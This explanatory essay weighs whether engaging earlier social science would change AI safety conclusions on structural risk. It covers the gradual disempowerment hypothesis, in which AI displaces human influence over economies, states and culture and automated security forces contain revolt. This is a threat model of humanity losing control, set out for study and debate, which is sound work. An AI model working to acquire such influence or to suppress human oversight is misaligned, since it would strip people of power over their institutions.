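# Would engaging earlier social science change what AI safety research concludes about structural risk?

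## What the dispute is about

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, without any system failing or anyone misusing one. It is a fairly recent subject within AI safety, the field that studies how AI might do harm on a large scale. Some AI safety researchers now argue that humanity could slowly lose control of its future as economies, governments and cultures come to need people less.

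Political scientists, economists and sociologists have long studied how people gain and lose influence over such institutions. Critics say that the AI safety work repeats or ignores their findings. If the critics are right, the work may only need more citations. But the danger may also look different or less probable, or call for other measures, once someone checks it against the older research.

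### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, and misuse, where people use a working system to do harm, such as by faking video. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the faulty machine or the malicious user, when the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

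Their example is Europe's railway system in 1914. The trains ran as designed, and no one misused them. But the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on a world war that many of the governments involved thought of as defensive.

On this account, a risk is structural if it would stay about as high had any one person acted differently, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. An ordinary case of misuse or accident, by contrast, would go away if the malicious user were stopped or the engineer were more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

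Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace influence in both directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. If AI helped a rival track those hidden missiles and submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars and they felt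 they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The concept has loose boundaries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to mean that the problem lay in the structure and no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The Uber case does not fit that definition very well, since somebody switched off a brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws heavily on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, allows for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse, largely to identify more things that governments might change.

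### The gradual disempowerment argument

Six years later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) applied this way of thinking to the fate of humanity in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over economies, states and culture step by step as AI replaces them in each. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" is relative to stories in which AI systems seize control suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues base their case on the following six claims, put here in plain words.

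1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that on the whole produce what people want. Nothing about those systems guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep the systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. This unintended influence is easy to miss, since no society has ever been without it.
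3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and so widen the gap.
5. The systems are connected, so that trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. Companies that grow rich by automating can spend the money on influencing policy, and the policy can make them richer.
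6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed and protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe.

None of this requires an AI system that plots against anyone. In their view, making every system do what its designers intend would not prevent it, because the designers and their customers face the same competitive pressure. A company or ministry that keeps people in jobs a machine could do better will tend to fall behind one that replaces them.

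Government revenue illustrates the argument. Most states now tax what people earn and spend, which gives governments a practical reason to want citizens healthy, educated and working, and gives citizens something to bargain with. If AI did most of the work and a government lived on taxes on AI profits, it would lose little revenue when citizens stopped working, emigrated or refused to pay. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to secure its citizens' representation. Elections could go on as before for a long time, but the government would lose less by disregarding its citizens than it does now.

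Taxes are one of three ways in which, on their account, states depend on people. A government that rules by force also needs soldiers and police who will obey, and human soldiers and police sometimes refuse. Finally, states currently need people to write, interpret and apply the law. AI could make states less dependent on people in all three ways. It could also give them far more influence over what citizens believe and do, making it harder for citizens to organize against the change.

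### The dependence argument

The six claims depend on another claim about the past and present, called the dependence argument. It says that institutions serve people largely because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues go further and hold that the systems of society have stayed in line with human interests *only* because those systems needed people to take part.

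The conclusion does not follow without some version of this premise. Mass replacement of workers would still be an economic upheaval, but a state that served its people for other reasons, such as a constitutional obligation or its officials' belief in serving them, could go on doing so after it stopped needing them. States already support many people who do no paid work, above all pensioners. They may do so out of law and loyalty, or because pensioners vote and have working children who would object. For the dependence argument to hold, the second kind of explanation must be the main one across many countries and periods.

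This premise is unusual for AI safety research because it is a causal claim about why governments, employers and armies have treated people as they have. Experiments on AI systems cannot settle it. Social scientists test such claims against historical cases, and they often disagree about them.

The strength of the premise matters too. If institutions have only ever treated people well because they needed them, then any large fall in that need is dangerous, whatever a country's other strengths. If need is just one of several reasons, a country might lose it and remain tolerably well governed, and the danger would depend on how strong the other reasons were and whether AI weakened them as well.

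Kulveit and colleagues say openly that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. What they propose falls into four kinds:

- measuring and monitoring how much influence has already passed from people to AI;
- preventing AI from gaining too much influence, for example by reserving certain decisions for humans or taxing the revenue AI brings in;
- strengthening the influence of people, among other things through faster and more representative democratic procedures;
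- research on what they call system-wide alignment, meaning how to keep a whole civilization of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests, as opposed to keeping a single AI system under control.

They also call for work from economics, political science and sociology, so the complaint against them has to be more specific than that they overlooked these disciplines altogether.

### The charge of rediscovery

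Critics say that writers on AI present as new what social scientists worked out long ago. The clearest example is the image of a vast, inhuman intelligence that pursues its own ends and is indifferent to the people who depend on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* recounts how people have for generations described bureaucracies, nations and markets this way, as if each were a single mind with friendly or hostile aims, although none of them has intentions. It says that current descriptions of AI "regularly steal metaphors and ideas from these past debates". An earlier essay, Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), makes the same complaint about the shoggoth, an H. P. Lovecraft monster that became a popular picture of the large language model. It argues that fears of a sudden, machine-made transformation of the world "repackage old worries" about markets,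 bureaucracy and democracy, which can also look like devouring monsters to the people subject to them.

Both essays criticize the idea of a singularity, a rapid leap to superhuman AI, so neither directly answers Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument about gradual change is in one respect closer to the critics' position than to the one the critics attack, since it centers on markets and states and does not require a machine with a will of its own. This similarity makes the question of precedent harder to avoid, because political science has a large body of findings on how states come to neglect their citizens but not on machines that rewrite their own code.

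The technical side of the field faces a similar complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They say the newcomers do not engage with established academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Transformer connects this to a community that trains, funds and publishes largely within its own circle, often on its own forums. This is some evidence that the field neglects earlier work, but poor evidence that the neglect leads to wrong conclusions, because a reinvented method works as well as the original.

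### Credit and correction

People who complain of rediscovery may mean either of two things. One is that researchers have not credited earlier authors for an idea (attribution). The other is that researchers have not tested their claims against the findings and disputes of an earlier literature and revised the claims that fail (engagement).

Attribution and engagement can each occur without the other. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes in a footnote that one of its ideas is "essentially the same idea" as what Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had called a Robust Agent-Agnostic Process (roughly, a process that leads to the same outcome whichever particular agents take part in it). This attribution is good practice, but it doesn't change any of the post's arguments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe went a little further. They openly took the contrast between structure and agency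 from the social sciences, and they asked social scientists and historians to join the discussion because these scholars spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science, and Dafoe had published on the causes of war. The idea of structural risk was therefore developed with some knowledge of social science, but this doesn't settle whether its later and more ambitious forms have been tested in the way engagement requires.

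Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they have not. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. He writes that both use sociology, economics and political science "only superficially". His main evidence is that in each scenario one change reinforces the next, and neither includes negative feedback, a response such as protest or regulation that slows or reverses the change that caused it. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, given how often disruptive technology has provoked organized resistance.

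Jedlička's charge is about engagement with earlier social science, so a longer bibliography would not answer it. The charge is also somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that economic pressure would shift politics and culture in ways that reinforce it and so weaken resistance. Jedlička acknowledges that they also touch on revolution, which they expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to contain. He can fairly say that they assume opposition would fail without testing that assumption against the record of cases in which it succeeded. He grants that some paths may end in something like disempowerment.

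### Three ways a conclusion can change

His position shows that "changing the conclusion" is ambiguous. A conclusion about structural risk has a diagnosis (what the danger is), a likelihood (how probable it is and by what path) and a set of priorities (what to do first). Evidence can change one of these without changing the others.

Suppose researchers compared many countries and found that governments that relied little on taxing their citizens treated them no worse than other governments did. That would count against the case of the state living on AI profits, and anyone who had relied on that case should think disempowerment less probable, at least by that path. The diagnosis would still hold, because Kulveit and colleagues also point to security forces and to law. A government that no longer needed human soldiers could still be dangerous for the reason they give. The priorities might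 well stay the same too, if the top measures did not depend on taxation.

Once investigators of the Uber crash learned that engineers had disabled the brake, the diagnosis changed from a weak vision system to pressure on the people who built the car. The discovery did not show how often such cars would crash, but it changed the remedy, since better vision software would not have helped.

Priorities can also change without any change in what someone thinks the danger is or how probable they think it is. A common response to the prospect of mass unemployment is redistribution, in which AI does the work and the state shares out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this leaves people relying on the state to keep serving them when it no longer needs their labor. To someone who accepts this point, payments to citizens look less like a solution, and measures that protect citizens' power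 over the government that pays them look more urgent.

A finding matters to someone who has to act only if it changes what they would choose, and this can be quantified. For example, a foundation might fund monitoring of AI's influence over government whether it thinks disempowerment is probable or only possible. A historical study that moved it from one view to the other would be worth having as knowledge but wouldn't change the grant. If the study instead showed that monitoring does little unless some agency has the staff and legal powers to act on the results, the foundation should spend the money elsewhere, even if its estimate of the danger didn't change.

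## The case that only the credits would change

One answer to the charge of rediscovery is that it is true but doesn't change the conclusions. AI safety researchers would credit the people who had their ideas first, but would still see the same danger, think it about as likely and recommend the same measures. This position is a reconstruction from how these researchers use social science, not a particular author's declared view.

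David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, comes fairly close to making this case. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025, he called himself an amateur in sociology, history and economics and hoped that specialists would feel baited into doing a better job. He also complained that most of them will not consider machines that compete with people in every domain. If he is right, someone could read much of the existing literature and find little on the case that worries him. Still, he was asking for corrections, which suggests he expected some of them to matter.

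The position doesn't depend on his endorsement, because most of the support for it is public. Kulveit and colleagues already build on social science, and four years before them another writer had used theories of how democracy arose to reach much the same diagnosis.

### What the main paper takes from social science

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites about seventy works. Many are by AI researchers, but its argument about states relies mostly on social scientists. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in holding that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed their labor, taxes and military service. They draw on the political scientist Margaret Levi for the point that a state can keep order and collect taxes only if most people comply without constant coercion. They cite Michael Lipsky's work on street-level bureaucrats, such as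 police officers and caseworkers, to show that officials use human judgment when they apply general laws to particular people. They take the rentier state from Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani as an existing example of a government that needs its people less, because it is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing its citizens.

The broader premises have similar origins. The paper cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the first of its six claims, that people influence large social systems, which then shape people's future. Its account of work comes largely from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work. They also consider whether AI could multiply so fast that basic necessities become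 unaffordable, leaving people too weak to defend their property rights.

Kulveit and colleagues engage with Korinek and Stiglitz's reasoning as well as citing it. They observe that the existing debate often concerns power concentrating among a few people, and they add that much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves. They came to this disagreement about where the danger lies by following the economists' reasoning to its conclusion. They also call for help from other disciplines, including anthropology and institutional theory.

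So a defender can say that social scientists had already described most of the paper's mechanisms. More citations would show that the ideas are older than they look, but would not change the incentives of a government that stopped needing taxpayers.

### Garfinkel's earlier route

Ben Garfinkel (2021) asked in *Is democracy a fad?* whether the spread of democracy would last. He works on AI governance, but his post begins with ancient states and brings in automation only near the end. He defines a proper democracy as a state whose most important figures owe their positions, at least indirectly, to elections in which a large share of the people can vote and their votes count roughly equally.

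Garfinkel starts with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past, before considering the particulars of the present case. States have existed for about five thousand years, and dictatorship was the normal way to run them for all but the last two hundred. Some small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries, then lost it. Other trends have also lasted that long and then ended. Europeans took up witch-hunting on a large scale in the sixteenth century and had nearly abandoned it by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel admits that some trends have held for much longer, among them the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states themselves. At this stage he concludes only that two hundred years of democratic growth is too short a record to justify much optimism.

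He then asks why democracy spread when it did, and borrows his answer from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain it by what elites stand to lose from sharing power and from refusing to share it. Industrialization changed both. Landowners have reason to fear voters who want to divide up the land, but a car factory is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from some of what voters ask for, such as tax-funded primary schools, because they need educated workers. Refusing to share power became riskier because people in cities can gather more easily, and governments with mass armies had trained and armed the people they were refusing.

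Automation could undo these changes one by one. Once machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and refusals to serve would no longer hurt the elite, and machines may put down protests more effectively than human police. The elite would also have more to fear from the vote. Garfinkel expects that many people would live on welfare payments, that great fortunes would no longer be visibly connected to merit, and that demands to redistribute them would grow. Schooling and freedom for ordinary people would contribute nothing to growth, so the elite would have no self-interested reason to provide them.

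Garfinkel describes this as a valley between industrialization and widespread automation, the one stretch of history where conditions suit democracy. He estimated about an 80% chance that, under certain conditions, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now. This number may make him sound surer of his theory than he was. He wrote that the base rate alone makes a major decline more likely than not, and that adding the economic theories makes the analysis "much murkier", though not reassuring.

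*Gradual Disempowerment* clearly overlaps with Garfinkel's post. In both, people lose political influence because nobody needs their work, military service or consent, and both predict that automated policing will remove the threat of revolt. Yet the paper's bibliography includes neither the post nor anything by Acemoglu and Robinson. If the critics' complaint were only about attribution, this would be a good example of it, and two more citations would fix it.

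The two arguments agree on the diagnosis for states, but that agreement doesn't extend to the likelihood. They also differ on who loses power. In Garfinkel's account, ordinary people lose it to an elite, while Kulveit and colleagues think the elite may lose it too. Garfinkel was thinking in centuries, whereas Duvenaud told Wiblin he saw a 70 to 80 percent chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100, a figure that also covers sudden AI takeovers.

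### What the agreement is worth

Two people reaching the same conclusion by separate routes is evidence for it, because each could have reached a different one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you give a diagnosis a 20 percent chance of being right, and you think a careful analyst is three times as likely to reach it if it is right as if it is wrong. When one analyst reaches it, your odds should triple from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent. When a second analyst reaches it independently, the odds triple again to 9:4, or about 69 percent.

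But if the other analyst applied the same theory to the same facts, the agreement mostly shows that neither made a mistake in applying it, and is only weak evidence that the theory is true. If the theory is false, they are both wrong, and your estimate should stay near 43 percent.

The arguments of Garfinkel and of Kulveit and colleagues fall somewhere between these cases. Garfinkel's base rate is independent, since it needs no theory of why governments treat people well, but it has nothing to do with AI and is not very strong. One reader objected that Garfinkel had shown that some two-century trends reverse but not how many, and that "often" could mean one in twenty. Garfinkel welcomed the point and said he would like to see a database of such trends.

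The part of Garfinkel's argument that concerns AI is much less independent. Tilly writes about war and taxes, and Acemoglu and Robinson about elites and revolt, so the two arguments use different theories, but the theories are closely related. In each, rulers make concessions to people who could otherwise withhold something or cause trouble. If those concessions owed more to beliefs, religion or pressure from abroad, both arguments would overstate what automation puts at risk. Garfinkel concedes that his framework leaves out obviously important factors, "especially cultural factors", and that he had not read all that much about democracy.

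The authors also belong to overlapping circles. Garfinkel thanks Allan Dafoe, whose work on structural risk came two years earlier, for conversations about AI and politics, and they are among the co-authors of two works in the bibliography of *Gradual Disempowerment*. People who already worry about AI are more likely to adopt theories on which automation looks dangerous, so when two of them do, their choices are not independent. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) adds even less independent support, because it starts from the same premises as Garfinkel, that democracy is historically exceptional and that the conditions behind it may not last.

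A second reader's comment on Garfinkel's post suggests a more specific weakness. This reader recommended research on democratic backsliding, the decay of established democracies, and reported a common finding that a democracy becomes fairly hard to overturn once it has settled in. Norms change, power moves and the army takes on a different role, so a democracy may outlive some of the conditions that produced it. The reader thought this research should make people more optimistic than Garfinkel's post was. Garfinkel, who had looked at the research only briefly, doubted that a democracy could last for centuries after the original conditions had gone, and he may be right. Kulveit and colleagues likewise use the causes that made states responsive to predict what will happen when those causes disappear, and they cite none of the works that the reader listed. The research bears on how likely the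 predicted outcomes are, but neither Garfinkel nor Kulveit and colleagues had tested their arguments against it.

### Schools and the fear of rebellion

The defender also relies on the bibliography, but a citation can credit a work without engaging with its argument. In their section on states, Kulveit and colleagues use most of the works they cite to support a sentence or two, and do not discuss objections to them. To see whether that matters, we have to compare the section with a work it cites.

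One citation is easy to check because it supports a specific historical claim. Kulveit and colleagues write that states had a reason to pay for public education because they needed an educated workforce and a motivated army, and that universal schooling and broad political participation can be understood as "necessary responses to the state's dependence on its citizenry". They cite a study of violent conflict and state capacity in sub-Saharan Africa and an article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for this.

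In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan (2022) asks why undemocratic governments built schools for the poor. In Europe and Latin America, most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived. She argues that elites acted out of fear. Reformers had long said that schools could teach children to obey, but other members of the elite thought schools were a waste of money. Violent uprisings persuaded these doubters that the masses were more dangerous than they had supposed and that force might not be enough to control them. They then came to see schools as a way to raise a generation that would accept its place.

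To test this, Paglayan assembled primary school enrollment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. For 23 of them, she had data from before and after a civil war. She compared each of these with countries that had not yet had a civil war, year by year, from ten years before the outbreak to twenty years after it. Enrollment moved in parallel in the two groups before the wars, then grew faster in the countries that had fought. In the twelve cases where the war took place under a nondemocratic government, an average of 20 percent of children had been in school just beforehand, and Paglayan estimates that the war raised this by 11.2 percentage points within twenty years. Banking crises had no such effect, which counts against the idea that any large shock would raise enrollment.

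She cautions that something else may have happened to the war-torn countries at about the same time, and that enrollment reflects what parents wanted as well as what governments built. The comparison also doesn't show why governments acted, so she turned to Chile, where in 1859 rebels from the northern mining province of Atacama at first outnumbered government troops by four to one. Congress had failed to pass national school bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860, the year after the war. President Manuel Montt had hardly mentioned primary schools in his speeches to Congress before the war. A month after it ended, he told members that their most urgent task was to create a system of common schools to correct the masses' "bad habits."

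The new schools went mainly to Atacama. Provinces where the government had easily put down the rebellion got about as many as provinces that had never rebelled. Paglayan considers whether the government was trying to placate Atacama, but the rebels wanted the Church out of public affairs and the government gave them heavily Catholic schools. Neighboring Coquimbo also had copper and silver but did not see similar growth, which suggests that the government was not trying to train skilled miners. The sharpest expansion came in 1864, when Chile was at peace with its neighbors and national revenue had been falling, so neither a foreign war nor rising revenue explains it well.

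Paglayan's evidence supports the sentence in *Gradual Disempowerment* if "dependence" includes a ruler's need for people not to rebel. The paper does say elsewhere that the threat of an uprising restrains even autocrats. But it explains schooling by the state's need for workers and soldiers, and Paglayan argues against both explanations for Chile. She also points out that Prussia began building schools before it had industry, while England, which industrialized first, lagged behind the rest of Europe. She does accept that industrial plans drove schooling in East Asia in the 1950s, which fits the paper's examples of South Korea and Taiwan, and that rivalry between states played a part in nineteenth-century Europe. Her article therefore complicates the sentence's account of why states built schools, but does not refute it.

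The larger difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues offer schooling as an example of something people gained because the state needed them. In Paglayan's account, the state needed people to be quiet and used schooling to try to change them. She does not claim that the lessons worked, and a child taught to read in order to absorb a catechism could go on to read other things. But if her account is right, a government's dependence on its citizens can lead it to mold them as well as serve them, and a count of public services will overstate how much good the dependence did.

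Her findings could also strengthen part of the gradual disempowerment argument. If rulers acted mainly because they feared revolt, then people are protected more by their ability to frighten a government than by their usefulness as workers. Paglayan's account of France fits this reading. In the unrest of 1830 to 1832, members of the National Guard joined the crowds, which showed the government that it could not rely on force, and a national school law followed in 1833. A government with automated police would not have that problem. This reading would make automated policing a more pressing concern than unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues could have drawn that emphasis from Paglayan's article but did not.

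Paglayan's explanation has its own exceptions. According to *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, an Education Next review of her later book, almost all white men in the United States could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for common schools began. The American Civil War did not set off the state school-building that she finds elsewhere. Southern states did start school systems after the war, but newly enfranchised Black citizens had pressed for them. That looks more like voters getting what they asked for than rulers acting out of need or fear. But Paglayan suggests that the United States may fit her theory, because its early leaders proposed schools after the rebellions of the 1780s and 1790s.

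A defender of the credits-only view can reply that the sentence about schools is a side remark, and the arguments from taxes, soldiers and officials do remain without it. A single citation also cannot show how the other seventy or so would fare. But schooling is not quite a side remark, since Duvenaud also says in the Wiblin interview that countries gain better armies and more productive economies by educating their citizens and giving them political power. Garfinkel relies on the same idea when he says that owners of industry came to favor primary schools because they needed educated workers. Paglayan's evidence therefore challenges both arguments at the same point, and citing Garfinkel in *Gradual Disempowerment* would not have revealed the problem.

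## The case that priorities would move to institutions, labor and regulation

Other critics think that taking social science seriously would change the field's priorities as well as its citations. Most of them would put less effort into technical research on AI systems and more into laws, public agencies and workers' organizations. They come from philosophy, labor advocacy and economics, and they disagree on whether disempowerment is a danger at all.

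### Resistance and upheaval

Jedlička criticizes gradual disempowerment most directly. His complaint that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is part of a broader objection that they are technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops by its own logic and society merely undergoes the results. He says the public become "relatively static onlookers." He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. He then describes several social processes that could redirect the path.

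People act on their interpretation of a technology, whether or not it is accurate. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the true cause of a wave of layoffs may matter less politically than whether the public blames AI for it.

Beliefs can lead people to mobilize, which provokes the other side to mobilize too. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists," whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals," who have lost work or autonomy to it. He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and strikes in the creative industries, and he notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize.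 But he also says that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. His history is therefore better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that the resistance fails.

Early choices can also become hard to undo, which social scientists call path dependence. An 1846 law settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others in the United States. Jedlička expects similarly lasting effects from decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models for anyone to run or keep them on their own servers.

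Countries will also diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of worker protection and social insurance, may absorb job losses better than the United States, while China's ruling party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent," as Kulveit and colleagues predict. They argue, however, that countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence may fall behind those that don't, leaving the strongest economies in states where people have the least say. How long the differences last would then depend on how much it costs to protect that influence.

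Finally, people form attachments to AI systems and react against them. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and took comfort from them while separated from their mothers. People who grow fond of AI systems may defend them politically. Others may feel watched or directed by them and try to win back their freedom, a response known as reactance. Jedlička acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces human relationships over the long term.

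Several of these processes could speed up disempowerment. Loyalists would defend the industry, attachment would make people reluctant to restrict it, and path dependence could make an early mistake permanent. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that society would slide smoothly into disempowerment, but they don't show that disempowerment is less likely, since it could also follow a failed revolt.

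Jedlička's most original claim is that social upheaval could come before a technological singularity, not after it as people usually assume, because people may act on the expectation of superhuman AI before anyone has built it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. These reactions could stop the forecast of superhuman AI from coming true, or a government could suppress the opposition and leave the existing order stronger than before. His argument changes what the danger is as well as how likely it is, since violent conflict over AI becomes a risk even if superhuman AI never arrives.

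Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupts them. Societies have often corrected course after adopting a harmful technology, but he warns that this doesn't guarantee they will do so again. He also says that his mechanisms are not a predictive model. He would have researchers start by building branching scenarios and working out the conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive. Readers have to infer most new priorities from his paper, because he says little about policy beyond suggesting that redistribution, protected roles for people or other institutional measures might keep the hostile camps from forming.

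### A wider research agenda

The complaint that AI safety is too technical predates the gradual disempowerment paper. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. When they wrote, Britain had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce, and large AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

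Lazar and Nelson want priorities to change, starting with what researchers study and who takes part. They do not deny that future systems could be dangerous, since they write of "current and potential dangers." In November 2023 Lazar helped organize a meeting that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. In its account of the meeting, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted it, observed that much safety work still leaves out community advocacy groups, but left open what their role should be. The center also asked how the public could stay involved with the rules that guide a model's training, as citizens do when they contest a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience.

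Very little of this criticism applies to Kulveit and colleagues, who already study whole societies and invite other disciplines to help. The remaining difference is over who takes part, since participants in the Stanford discussion also looked to groups that represent the people affected.

### Safety and worker power

Brian Chen, policy director of the research organization Data & Society, is a more hostile critic who thinks "safety" is the wrong goal. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) warned that governments that adopt safe AI as their goal may end up with standards, audits and reporting requirements, and overlook the endless surveillance and decline of worker power that, in his view, make AI profitable. He wrote shortly after President Biden had signed an executive order on safe AI and Britain had announced an AI Safety Institute.

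Chen's evidence comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence." Murakawa argues that the phrase made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers turned to modernizing the police and checking that officers followed procedure, and the prison system grew enormously. Chen fears that activists who campaign for safe AI will likewise get to check how companies extract data and labor, but lose the ability to object to the extraction itself.

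One episode shows that a slogan can narrow a debate, but not how often this happens. And a law that requires audits doesn't stop anyone from strengthening unions. The concern is more serious where testing takes up most of the effort, because tests miss a lot. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* points out that even a well-run evaluation cannot by itself prevent harm once people use the model, and that the expertise to prevent it often lies outside the companies that build the models.

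Chen thinks the first concern should be companies' power over workers and personal data, though he sets out no program for reducing it. He also dismisses warnings of extinction, repeating other critics' charge that the people who make them are distracting the public from their own business interest in AI. That charge is about motives, and people with a financial interest can still be right about a danger. It is also aimed at fears of self-aware machines, a different risk from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

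### Choosing which machines to build

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a much longer historical argument for worker power. They hold that powerful people choose the direction of technology and that others can contest the choice. They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology eventually benefits everyone. Johnson told Viswanath, in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, that in Britain "eventually" meant about 120 years, from the 1720s to the 1840s, when children as young as six still pushed coal carts underground. Acemoglu said it took so long because employers used most of the new technology to replace workers rather than make them more productive, and because workers could not form legal unions or, for the most part, vote.

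The main example given of a better outcome is the United States after the Second World War. Unions were strong, democracy was fairly secure, and the government restrained the largest companies. The unions realized that employers would automate more if unions asked only for higher wages. So they also asked employers to train members and pay them to run the machines, rather than trying to keep the machines out. Many favorable conditions coincided in those decades, so the example cannot show how much the unions contributed on their own.

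In the same interview with Viswanath, Acemoglu said that neither techno-optimists nor people who worry about killer robots and existential risk address "the right concerns." He worries instead about automation that deepens inequality and about the manipulation of users, so his priorities differ too.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, turn the argument into policy. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable. One hypothetical tool lets untrained people service aircraft by following instructions, which makes a trained mechanic's knowledge worth less. Another advises trained mechanics and helps them with harder repairs, which makes their knowledge worth more. They sort technologies into five kinds and hold that only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, is unambiguously pro-worker. This bears directly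 on how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, a question that Kulveit and colleagues leave to future research.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine policy directions, including steering AI in health care and education, building AI expertise in government, taxing investment more evenly, enforcing competition law and giving workers a voice. Their reasons resemble the dependence argument applied to companies. A manager who can watch workers all day has less need to motivate them through generosity, and a manager in conflict with a union may avoid tools that make its members essential.

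Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a company may automate even when this lowers productivity, provided that its owners and managers gain. On this point they disagree with Kulveit and colleagues, who expect companies to automate mainly where machines do the work better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company produces 100 units of value, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. After automation it produces 95, of which workers get 40 and owners 55. The owners gain 15 although the total has fallen by 5. Preventing this kind of automation would make a society richer, although preventing automation that raises productivity would make it poorer.

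They cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which suggests that the motive is real. But they admit that there are no authoritative figures on how much AI development is aimed at automation, and rely on anecdotes instead.

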